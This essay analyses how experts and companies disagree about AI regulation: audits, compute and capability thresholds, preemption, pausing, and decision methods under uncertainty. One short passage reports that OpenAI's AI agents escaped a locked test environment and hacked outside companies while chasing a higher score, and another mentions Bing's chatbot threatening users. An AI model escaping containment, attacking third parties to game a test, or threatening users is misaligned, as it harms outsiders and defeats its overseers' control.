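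OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would provide secure places for testing, coordinate technical standards and share classified information about threats. Companies that took part would get an easier route to government contracts and protection from some state laws.

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal experts to evaluate advanced models. Both also saw a role for the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, although Anthropic wanted to preserve it and OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it. They differed on whether the government should ever compel a company to test. Their joint submission through the Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), does not address that question. It calls the science of AI safety "still nascent" and asks for more investment in it, which a company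 can support whatever its view on mandatory testing.

Other companies were more sceptical of mandatory rules. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory third-party audits. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors", and opposed rules based on what it considered speculation. Carvão and colleagues reply that lawsuits come only after harm has occurred, and that a society may prefer to prevent some harms altogether. Their objection is strongest for disasters such as epidemics, where no court could compensate the victims, and weaker for smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund.

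Some civil society groups wanted compulsory checks on AI, but for different risks. According to Government Technology, the Center for AI Policy called AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable" and asked for third-party national security audits of advanced models. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable audits for bias, because AI systems had already contributed to wrongful arrests and refused loans. A law that required only national security audits might do nothing about bias.

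Companies' opposition to compulsory testing is compatible with the near-unanimous support for audits in GovAI's 2023 survey, which didn't ask about legal requirements.

### Federal override of state laws

Companies agreed more about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators introduced that year and warned that a "patchwork" of rules would slow innovation. Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, and Meta complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment". Venture capitalists made the same request mainly on behalf of start-ups, which can't afford lawyers in fifty states.

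Anthropic's submission didn't mention preemption, which its competitors discussed at length. The omission could mean opposition, indifference or a decision to use its ten pages for other subjects.

Carvão and colleagues report that civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments, but their main example is weak evidence for this. They quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as writing that state legislatures "have begun to grapple with questions of fairness and legal compliance". This describes what the states were doing, and a group that wanted one strong federal law could have written it too.

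Preemption can also strengthen or weaken the rules, depending on what replaces the state laws. IAPP found frequent calls for a national privacy law that would override state ones and protect people everywhere. The General Catalyst Institute, an investor's policy group, wanted a national standard for AI. OpenAI wanted companies in its voluntary federal programme to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. A company in that programme could avoid a state's compulsory tests without facing any federal ones. Two organisations could therefore both support preemption but disagree completely about testing.

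### What the July 2025 plan adopted

The White House released its plan on 23 July 2025. As IAPP notes, the plan has no legal force of its own, although Trump signed three binding executive orders on related subjects the same day.

The plan was closer to OpenAI's position on testing than to Anthropic's. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, which both companies had wanted. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed it for recognising that the most powerful models may soon create new dangers. But the plan did not require developers to test their models, and IAPP found no safeguards for high-risk uses beyond some work by NIST, the federal standards agency.

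The White House gave companies part of what they wanted on state laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws requires an act of Congress, where a moratorium on state AI laws had just failed. The plan instead told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) quotes the plan as opposing funding for states with "burdensome" rules while respecting states' right to pass "prudent laws". A state considering compulsory tests would not know which description the administration would apply to them. Just Security argued that the White House was trying to create a "regulatory vacuum" in the states, because it offered them no federal standard to adopt.

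Critics also found some of their own requests in the plan. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the plan "action without vision or direction" in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, but he thought some experts' comments had reached the White House, including those on building better ways to evaluate AI.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, such as security and AI development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns about AI's effects on people's lives. Overlap in topics is weak evidence of influence, because the administration had announced its main aims before anyone commented. Some of the plan's priorities also had little support in the comments. For example, IAPP found that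 only a few organisations had raised "woke AI", which the White House made a top priority.

The plan did not mention copyright, the subject of nearly all the individual comments. But in his speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation.

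## Where experts agree and where they split, measure by measure

Several of the studies cover the same controls, but their wording and respondents differ. In the table, "GovAI" is the 2023 survey of lab practices by Schuett and colleagues, and "Thresholds" is the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Percentages are the share of respondents who agreed, and other figures are mean agreement scores on a scale from −2 to 2. Uuk and colleagues' results are ranges because they asked about four risks separately.

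| Control | Results | How firm the agreement is | What no survey here asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | GovAI 98%; Uuk and colleagues 70–86% | Firm | How much delay or cost is acceptable |
| Third-party audits | GovAI 98%; Uuk and colleagues 62–87%; Thresholds 1.28 for accredited auditors | Firm, if the auditors are accredited | Whether the law should require them |
| Incident reporting | GovAI 96%; Uuk and colleagues 70–91% | Firm | Which incidents count, and the penalty for hiding one |
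| Compute thresholds | Thresholds 0.28 for having any, 0.68 for using them to pick models for scrutiny | Split on their role; firm that compute alone is not enough | What the number should be |
| Capability thresholds | Thresholds 1.13 | Fairly firm on having them; split on pausing when a model passes one | Which abilities, and at what level |
| Limits on open weights | GovAI 84% for keeping powerful models closed unless shown to be safe; most UCL respondents favour open source; Thresholds split on separate rules | Split, probably between specialists and the wider field | The same question, put to both groups |
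| Pausing development | GovAI 92%; Thresholds 0.50 to 1.27, depending on the trigger | Firm only when the question assumes serious danger | How long a pause should last, and who ends it |

The table omits the MIT Delphi study and the AI Impacts survey because neither asked about any of these seven controls. Williams and colleagues' forecasts are relevant to open weights, but they combined closed weights with other safeguards, so they give no separate figure for closed weights.

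### From principle to detail

Experts tend to agree on general principles and to agree less on questions about numbers, authority or consequences. Comparing different surveys is a poor test of this pattern because both the respondents and the questions differ. A better test is to compare how the same people answered a general statement and a more demanding one.

In GovAI's survey, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it (a mean score of 1.90). Support was slightly lower for assessing risks before training (94%, 1.65). It fell to 80% (1.14) for repeating the assessment after a significant update, which seven people opposed, and to 78% (0.97) for assessing a model before using it internally. The last two measures would make labs assess their models far more often. Both would also have labs treat updates and internal use like a new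 release in other ways, which may have reduced support.

Numbers had a similar effect in the thresholds survey. Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. Respondents rejected a single compute threshold (−0.53) and a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), but they also showed little enthusiasm for several tiers.

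Respondents agreed that a company should add safeguards when its model passes a capability threshold (1.23). They were much more divided on whether companies should be mainly responsible for identifying and implementing those safeguards. That statement had the fourth-widest spread of answers in the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.919.

Respondents' views on consequences were more mixed. They wanted companies to examine a model further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral on average about automatically barring it from release. Schuett and colleagues write in their summary that, apart from reporting a breach, experts "did not agree on what measures AI companies should take". That overstates the disagreement, given the scores for adding safeguards and for pausing at a red line (1.27).

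Lower agreement also rarely meant opposition. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings in GovAI's survey expressed any disagreement. When a detailed statement scored lower, it was mostly because people chose "somewhat agree", "neutral" or "I don't know" instead of "strongly agree".

Incident reporting is the best counterexample to the pattern, because it shows that naming an authority doesn't reduce support by itself. GovAI's statement said that labs should report accidents and near misses to "appropriate state actors" and other labs, and 49 of 51 people agreed. Fewer agreed that labs should notify these same groups before releasing a powerful model (73% for state actors and 42% for other labs).

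Schuett and colleagues speculate that registering large training runs scored relatively low because respondents weren't sure which state body would be appropriate. But the statement on reporting incidents was almost as vague about which body it meant. It seems more likely that respondents cared about timing, because advance notice gives somebody a chance to object and hold up a release, which a report after an accident does not.

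Experts outside GovAI's sample also support reporting. Uuk and colleagues' experts, few of whom worked in industry, rated incident reporting at or near the top for most risks. Most respondents to the thresholds survey wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model passes a threshold.

Detail can also raise support. Specifying that auditors must be accredited raised their score from 0.46 to 1.28, presumably because it eased doubts about who would do the audits. People probably hesitate less over detail itself than over details that make a rule more expensive or give someone the power to say no.

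### Wording, sample and date

Some of the largest differences between studies come mainly from wording. GovAI's respondents gave pausing a score of 1.61, while respondents to the thresholds survey gave it 0.50 when the trigger was a capability threshold. But GovAI's statement referred to "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, which is closer to a red line, and pausing at a red line scored 1.27 in the thresholds survey. Using that score removes about two-thirds of the gap. The rest could come from the sample, since GovAI chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, or from the eighteen months between the surveys.

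Wording probably also explains much of the gap between the GovAI survey and Uuk and colleagues' survey on registering large training runs, though who was surveyed may matter too. In the GovAI survey, academics rated registration 1.64 on average and lab staff rated it 0.87, so a panel with more academics might have shown more support. But with only 11 academics, that difference was not statistically significant.

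GovAI and UCL worded their questions on open weights differently, but the difference in who answered them probably matters more. The two groups have very different jobs, and one safety condition in the wording seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between their answers.

The effect of date is the hardest to isolate, because none of the surveys in the table asked the same people the same question twice. The answers on internal use are the most likely to be out of date. In 2023, GovAI's example of internal use was "using models for writing code". In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A lab's internal use of its newest model can now affect how soon a more dangerous one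 exists, so experts who were indifferent to the question in 2023 might not be today.

### The dispute over slowing development

Surveys have covered deliberate slowing of AI development less than any control in the table. Two statements in GovAI's survey came close to proposing it. 80% of respondents agreed that labs should increase the computation used for their largest training runs only gradually, though the statement gave no rate, and 57% agreed that labs should not release models far more capable than existing ones. When GovAI asked what its list had missed, the suggestions included considering caps on model size and tracking how far models can automate AI research, each mentioned only once.

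Three years later, companies were discussing the idea openly. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the pace of development might have to be managed to give society time to adapt.

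A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi points out that the signatories are asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

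### What a signature count leaves out

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure, and by August 2 the count had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The increase doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind.

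It is also unclear how many employees could have signed. The 1,324 who did would be 13% of 10,000 but only 1.3% of 100,000. The total depends on whether to count everyone at companies as large as Google and Meta or only those who work on AI, and on how many of them saw the letter. Even a known total wouldn't show how opinion divides, because a letter records only support. People who didn't sign may have opposed it, worried about their jobs, disliked one phrase or been on holiday. GovAI's survey was small, but Schuett and colleagues knew how many people they had invited, how many replied and how many of those disagreed.

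Signatures also hide disagreement among signatories. Someone who wants all frontier training to stop could sign a request for tools to control its pace, and so could someone who hopes nobody will ever use those tools. Amodei signed, then publicly opposed a pause four months later.

Comparing one letter with another doesn't help either. The AI Daily Brief reports that, only days earlier, essentially every major tech company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. That letter's signatories were companies rather than employees, and a person could consistently support both letters.

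The pacing letter is still good evidence for the narrower claim that some people inside these companies, not only outsiders, want such tools. More than a thousand people at the companies, including senior executives, signed it.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. The first two resemble the controls with the firmest support in the surveys. None of the surveys in the table included a question about a speed limit.

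The speed limit Amodei proposes for the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. His own company, Anthropic, adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei said this might grow, and that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to competitive pressure.

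Other companies also want limits, but not necessarily the ones Amodei proposes. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with labs proving their safeguards before each new level. Their limit depends on ability and Amodei's waiting period depends on time, so a company could meet one requirement without meeting the other. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly, which is compatible with other companies' general calls for regulation.

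David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Anthropic's delays show that a company can slow down by itself, at least a little, but a company that does so alone may fall behind. Participants in GovAI's 2023 workshop had already raised this problem, saying that labs might give up profit for safety only if other labs did the same. Amodei likewise argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

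In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large lab can absorb but a start-up with many small custom models can't. This objection is strong against a law that covers every model, but much weaker if the law covers only the few most advanced. A narrower law would again raise the question of where to set the threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter, so exempting them all would leave some of those concerns unaddressed.

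VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to go much further than Amodei and stop training new models entirely. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The dispute over a halt is therefore partly about two factual questions, whether developers can make the next models safe and whether China would stop if the US did. Someone who agrees with Amodei about the benefits could still favour a halt if they disagreed with him about safety.

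### Surveys that asked about speed

The few surveys of researchers' views on the speed of AI progress don't separate these positions. The 35% who preferred slower progress in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey could include people who wanted a 14-day wait and people who wanted a ten-year halt. The 2026 survey that Sandle reported combined slowing and stopping, which Amodei treats as opposites. Neither survey can show how many researchers would support his plan.

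A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders asked which risks and kinds of work deserved more resources, but not whether governments should slow AI down. Many respondents wanted more spending on advocacy and policy, which could mean campaigning for a pause or for better audits. One wrote that slowing or pausing AI should have been a category of its own, and would have given it much more. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, so they were much more worried than most AI researchers. Their median probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%.

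## Treating disagreement as uncertainty

An official deciding whether to adopt a rule can treat the expert disagreement in these surveys as a measure of uncertainty. If experts reach different estimates from the same evidence, an official who knows less than they do has little reason to be sure that one group is right. The official can instead give each view some probability and choose the policy with the best average result.

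Siding with one group of experts instead would require confidence that officials don't have. Waiting for everyone to agree is also a decision, and it leaves the harm unchecked. Officials also can't rely on asking the most eminent person in the field. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, review research on expert elicitation and report that credentials and peer recommendations don't predict how well someone judges uncertain facts. A diverse group's combined estimate tends to be more accurate than that of one well-credentialed person.

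The approach only works for disagreements about facts, because an official can't attach a probability to a difference in values.

### What the disagreement costs

Suppose an audit rule costs $100m a year. Half the experts say it would prevent $20m of harm a year, and the other half say $400m. An official who gives the two groups equal weight expects the rule to prevent

0.5 × $20m + 0.5 × $400m = $210m

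of harm, for a net gain of $110m a year. On that basis the official should adopt it, although there is an even chance that it will lose $80m a year.

Suppose the official could find out who was right before deciding. If the optimists were right, the official would adopt the rule and gain $300m. If the pessimists were right, the official would drop it and gain nothing. The average is 0.5 × $300m = $150m, which is $40m more than the official can expect without knowing. The knowledge is therefore worth up to $40m a year, an amount economists call the expected value of perfect information.

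Real studies are rarely perfect, and an imperfect one can be worth little. If a study had an 80% chance of giving the right answer, a negative result would still leave a 20% chance that the optimists were right. The rule would then have an expected loss of only $4m, so not adopting the rule would save little. The study would therefore be worth $2m a year, whereas one with a 90% chance of being right would be worth $21m.

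An official who delays the rule for a year to study it gives up an expected $110m to gain at most $40m in each later year, so even a perfect study would take almost three years to make up the loss. Adopting the rule and studying it at the same time would be better, provided the government could repeal it if it failed. Health economists face the same choice when they evaluate treatments. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* notes that waiting for more evidence can cause losses, and that expert judgements can help researchers decide what kind of study to run and how large to make it.

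The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to whether it matters for a decision. If half the experts put the benefit of audits at $110m and half at $1bn, they would disagree far more than in the original example, but all of them would put the benefit above the $100m cost. The disagreement would not affect the decision, so a study to settle it would be worth nothing for that decision. The disagreement could still matter for a different one, such as whether to spend $300m on a stricter rule.

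### Weighting the experts

Officials can check how much the result depends on the example's assumption of equal weights. *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2014) suggests starting with equal weights and then testing whether other weights would change the choice. The audit rule is worth adopting if the optimists get a weight above about 21%, so an official who gives them 40% and one who gives them 70% should both adopt it, and don't need to settle their difference.

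How an analyst combines experts' ranges also matters. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original range, but both experts think the quantity is very unlikely to fall there. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both possibilities, with about half the probability near each expert's range. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, use this example and call averaging the ranges a common and "rather severe mistake".

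Roger Cooke also developed a method for giving more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, to which the researchers know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers then score each expert on statistical accuracy, which measures whether the true answers fall within the expert's ranges about as often as the stated probabilities imply, and on informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weights depend on the product of the two scores, so an expert can't get a high weight by giving narrow ranges that are usually wrong or ranges too wide to be useful.

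Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts, in fields from food safety to melting ice sheets. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Experts also really do seem to differ in skill, because randomly shuffling answers among panel members produced smaller differences.

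Equal weights also did fairly well, as long as the researchers combined whole distributions. The usual shortcut, averaging the experts' central estimates, typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from an equal-weight combination and 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their central estimates averaged 533, while the middle of the combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

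Cooke's method is harder to apply to AI rules because it needs calibration questions that resemble the real one. Audit experts could be asked to predict how many serious flaws an outside team will find in a model next month, but skill at that may not carry over to estimating the harm that audits prevent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, even the people who best predicted the results of a laboratory trial disagreed widely about the chance of an epidemic. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment comparing Cooke's method with its main rivals that was large enough to show which works best.

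Researchers are already adapting such procedures to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one in which experts first practise on calibration exercises, then estimate how much language models would help an attacker at each step of an attack. The experts discuss their estimates, with superforecasters questioning their reasoning, and revise them before the researchers combine the results.

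### When the average is nobody's view

In his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan recommends that analysts generally show the range of expert judgements rather than combine them. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate change, warns that if experts use very different models of how the world works, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. The talk draws on his 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, which discusses when it makes sense to ask experts for probabilities at all.

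In an example from Athanassoglou and Bosetti, one expert says that the water in a container is freezing and another says it is boiling. If one of them must be right, anyone who plans for lukewarm water is certain to be wrong.

In the audit example, no expert believes that the rule would prevent $210m of harm. The average still gives the right expected gain if the official is only deciding whether to adopt a fixed rule. But suppose the official also has to decide how long an audit should last. One group thinks a week is enough to find anything worth finding, while the other thinks auditors will find nothing in less than three months. Averaging the two lengths gives an audit of about seven weeks, which both groups would call a waste of money. The official would do better to choose one of the two lengths, or to find out why the groups disagree.

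Morgan also says that a panel should cover all the major perspectives in a field but need not be a representative sample of it. Such a panel may have four people from a school of thought with forty members and four from one with four hundred. Giving their judgements equal weight would then produce a probability that depends on whom the organiser invited. Many of the AI surveys have a similar problem, though not by design, because their results depend on which employers and professional networks the respondents came from.

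Some decisions need a single distribution. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on forecasting patients' survival, points out that an estimate often feeds into a larger model with many other uncertain parts, and that running the whole analysis separately for each expert can become unmanageable. An analyst who combines the experts' answers can still publish the individual ones alongside the result.

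### Options that hold up under every view

Robust decision making avoids choosing weights at the start. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed the method for problems in which people can't agree on probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works. Analysts begin with a proposed policy and run computer models of it under hundreds or thousands of plausible futures. They then look for common features of the futures in which it fails, change the policy to deal with those failures and test it again. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well across the range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any one of them.

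Suppose the government could also adopt a lighter audit rule that covers only the most capable models. It would cost $30m a year and prevent $10m of harm according to the pessimists, or $270m according to the optimists. An option's "regret" is the difference between its result and the best available, assuming whichever group is being considered is right.

| Option | Net gain if pessimists are right | Net gain if optimists are right | Average | Largest regret |
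|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300m |
| Lighter rule | −$20m | $240m | $110m | $60m |
| Full rule | −$80m | $300m | $110m | $80m |

The two rules have the same average, but the lighter one has a lower maximum regret. An official who is unsure about the equal weights therefore has a reason to prefer it.

But "robust" has more than one meaning, and the result can depend on which one officials use. An official who wants the best worst-case net gain would choose no rule, because its net gain is never negative. Suppose instead that the official adds the remaining harm to the cost of the rule, and that the full rule would prevent all of the harm. The worst-case loss is then $400m with no rule, $160m with the lighter rule and $100m with the full rule, so the official would choose the full rule. Officials who use this method have to decide which losses they most want to avoid,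 and say so openly.

A compromise isn't always the robust option. Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied their method to experts' estimates of how much EU research funding would reduce the cost of solar power. Doubling the budget looked worthwhile even after they allowed for the experts' disagreement. A 50% increase was probably never the best choice, because either doubling the budget or leaving it unchanged looked better.

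Experts may also disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner (2020) argue in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* that the usual tools of policy analysis compare options within one description of the problem, and are poorly suited to debates about the description itself. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary product might want audits to look for different things than someone who thinks of it as a possible rival to humanity.

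### How far apart forecasts of major risks are

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. That gap may have little effect on policy. For example, a law that makes companies report serious incidents could be worth having at either 35% or 70%.

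Estimates of the chance of a much worse event varied more, depending on what the panel assumed about technology. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
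| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of an official's uncertainty about catastrophe could therefore come from uncertainty about how fast AI will progress, and new evidence about that arrives every month. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves laws and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died.

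Individuals can differ far more than these medians do. In the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%.

With a range like that, the method of averaging can matter more than the evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, almost entirely because of the higher estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.01%, or fifty times lower. An official who weights experts equally and takes the ordinary average lets the most worried ones largely determine the answer. That may be right, since a small chance that they are correct could justify considerable caution, but anyone who doubts their numbers has a strong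 reason to object to the whole procedure.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make that objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have counted thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

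They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't justify trusting these judgements, because it is almost no evidence of skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. To be 95% sure of telling the two apart by their scores, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

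They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number without a justification doesn't provide one. Rules against releasing open models, for instance, would burden companies and researchers who might reasonably reject the forecast used to support the rules.

The thought experiment shows only that exaggeration would be hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor offer separate reasons to suspect that forecasters do exaggerate. For example, people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a value judgement,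 and people exposed to a risk they never agreed to might place the burden elsewhere.

A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies to arguments against restrictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it.

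Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the guesswork either. Morgan reports that members of a scientific advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency were asked to attach probabilities to ordinary words. The lowest probability that they thought "likely" could mean varied among them by a factor of about ten thousand. Officials who hear that catastrophe is "unlikely" may therefore learn less than those who hear a doubtful 1%. Still, Morgan partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because he says that some subjects have no experts at prediction, however much people know about them, and that this is more likely the more the outcome depends on human behaviour.

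*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) offers a partial remedy, which is to treat an expert's judgement as a starting point and update it with Bayesian statistics as test results arrive. The final estimate will be little better than the original guess if the tests aren't relevant to the risk.

The objection applies to some estimates of an audit's value much more than to others. One expert might reach $400m a year by adding up losses from fraud and software failures that already happen, and a few years of data could show whether that figure is right. Another might reach the same $400m by multiplying a loss of $40 trillion by a 1-in-100,000 chance that an audit prevents it in a given year, which no record could confirm. An official should ask for the calculation as well as the total, and should be much more reluctant to base an expensive and irreversible restriction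 on the second kind of estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the danger with policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. This approach is close to robust decision making. They also think forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, can be useful. The reader who replied to them added that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. With that condition, inexpensive measures such as incident reporting still look good, but officials can no longer reject stronger measures just because they would be wasted if AI turned out to be safe.

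### Evidence before action, or action to get evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that any "highly committal" AI policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Existing evidence also over-represents harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions encouraged engineers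 to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it, for example by making them keep records or report incidents. They argue that poor understanding can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the US had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

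Bommasani and a larger group, which included Narayanan, moved closer to Casper and colleagues' position in July 2025. They argued that policy should be guided by evidence and should also speed up its collection. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They noted that experts differ most about risks for which there is only partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, and suggested that governments treat such disagreement as a reason to find out more.

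The remaining dispute is mainly about how much to make compulsory, which depends on the cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that a few large companies fill in, but less so for independent risk assessments, which are on the same list and could delay a release for months. The value of information gives a rough limit on how much a rule should cost for what it reveals. In the audit example, knowing whether audits work is worth at most $40m a year. A reporting rule that settled the question would be well worth $5m a year, but at $60m it would need some other benefit to justify it.

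## Treating disagreement as motivated reasoning

Giving a group of experts some weight makes sense only if its answers carry information. Suppose the experts who say an audit rule would prevent only $20m of harm all work for companies that would have to pay for the audits, and would say the same whatever the evidence showed. An official who gave their estimate half the weight would be counting the companies' wishes as evidence.

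Some AI experts own shares in AI companies, some live on grants from people who worry about AI, and some have publicly defended one side for years. If these interests largely determine their answers, officials can learn little about the facts from their disagreement.

### Honest but biased

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion that one's interests or loyalties favour, often without noticing. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes two kinds of motive. People who want to be accurate use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion tend to use the ones most likely to produce it, for example when they search their memories or judge evidence. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

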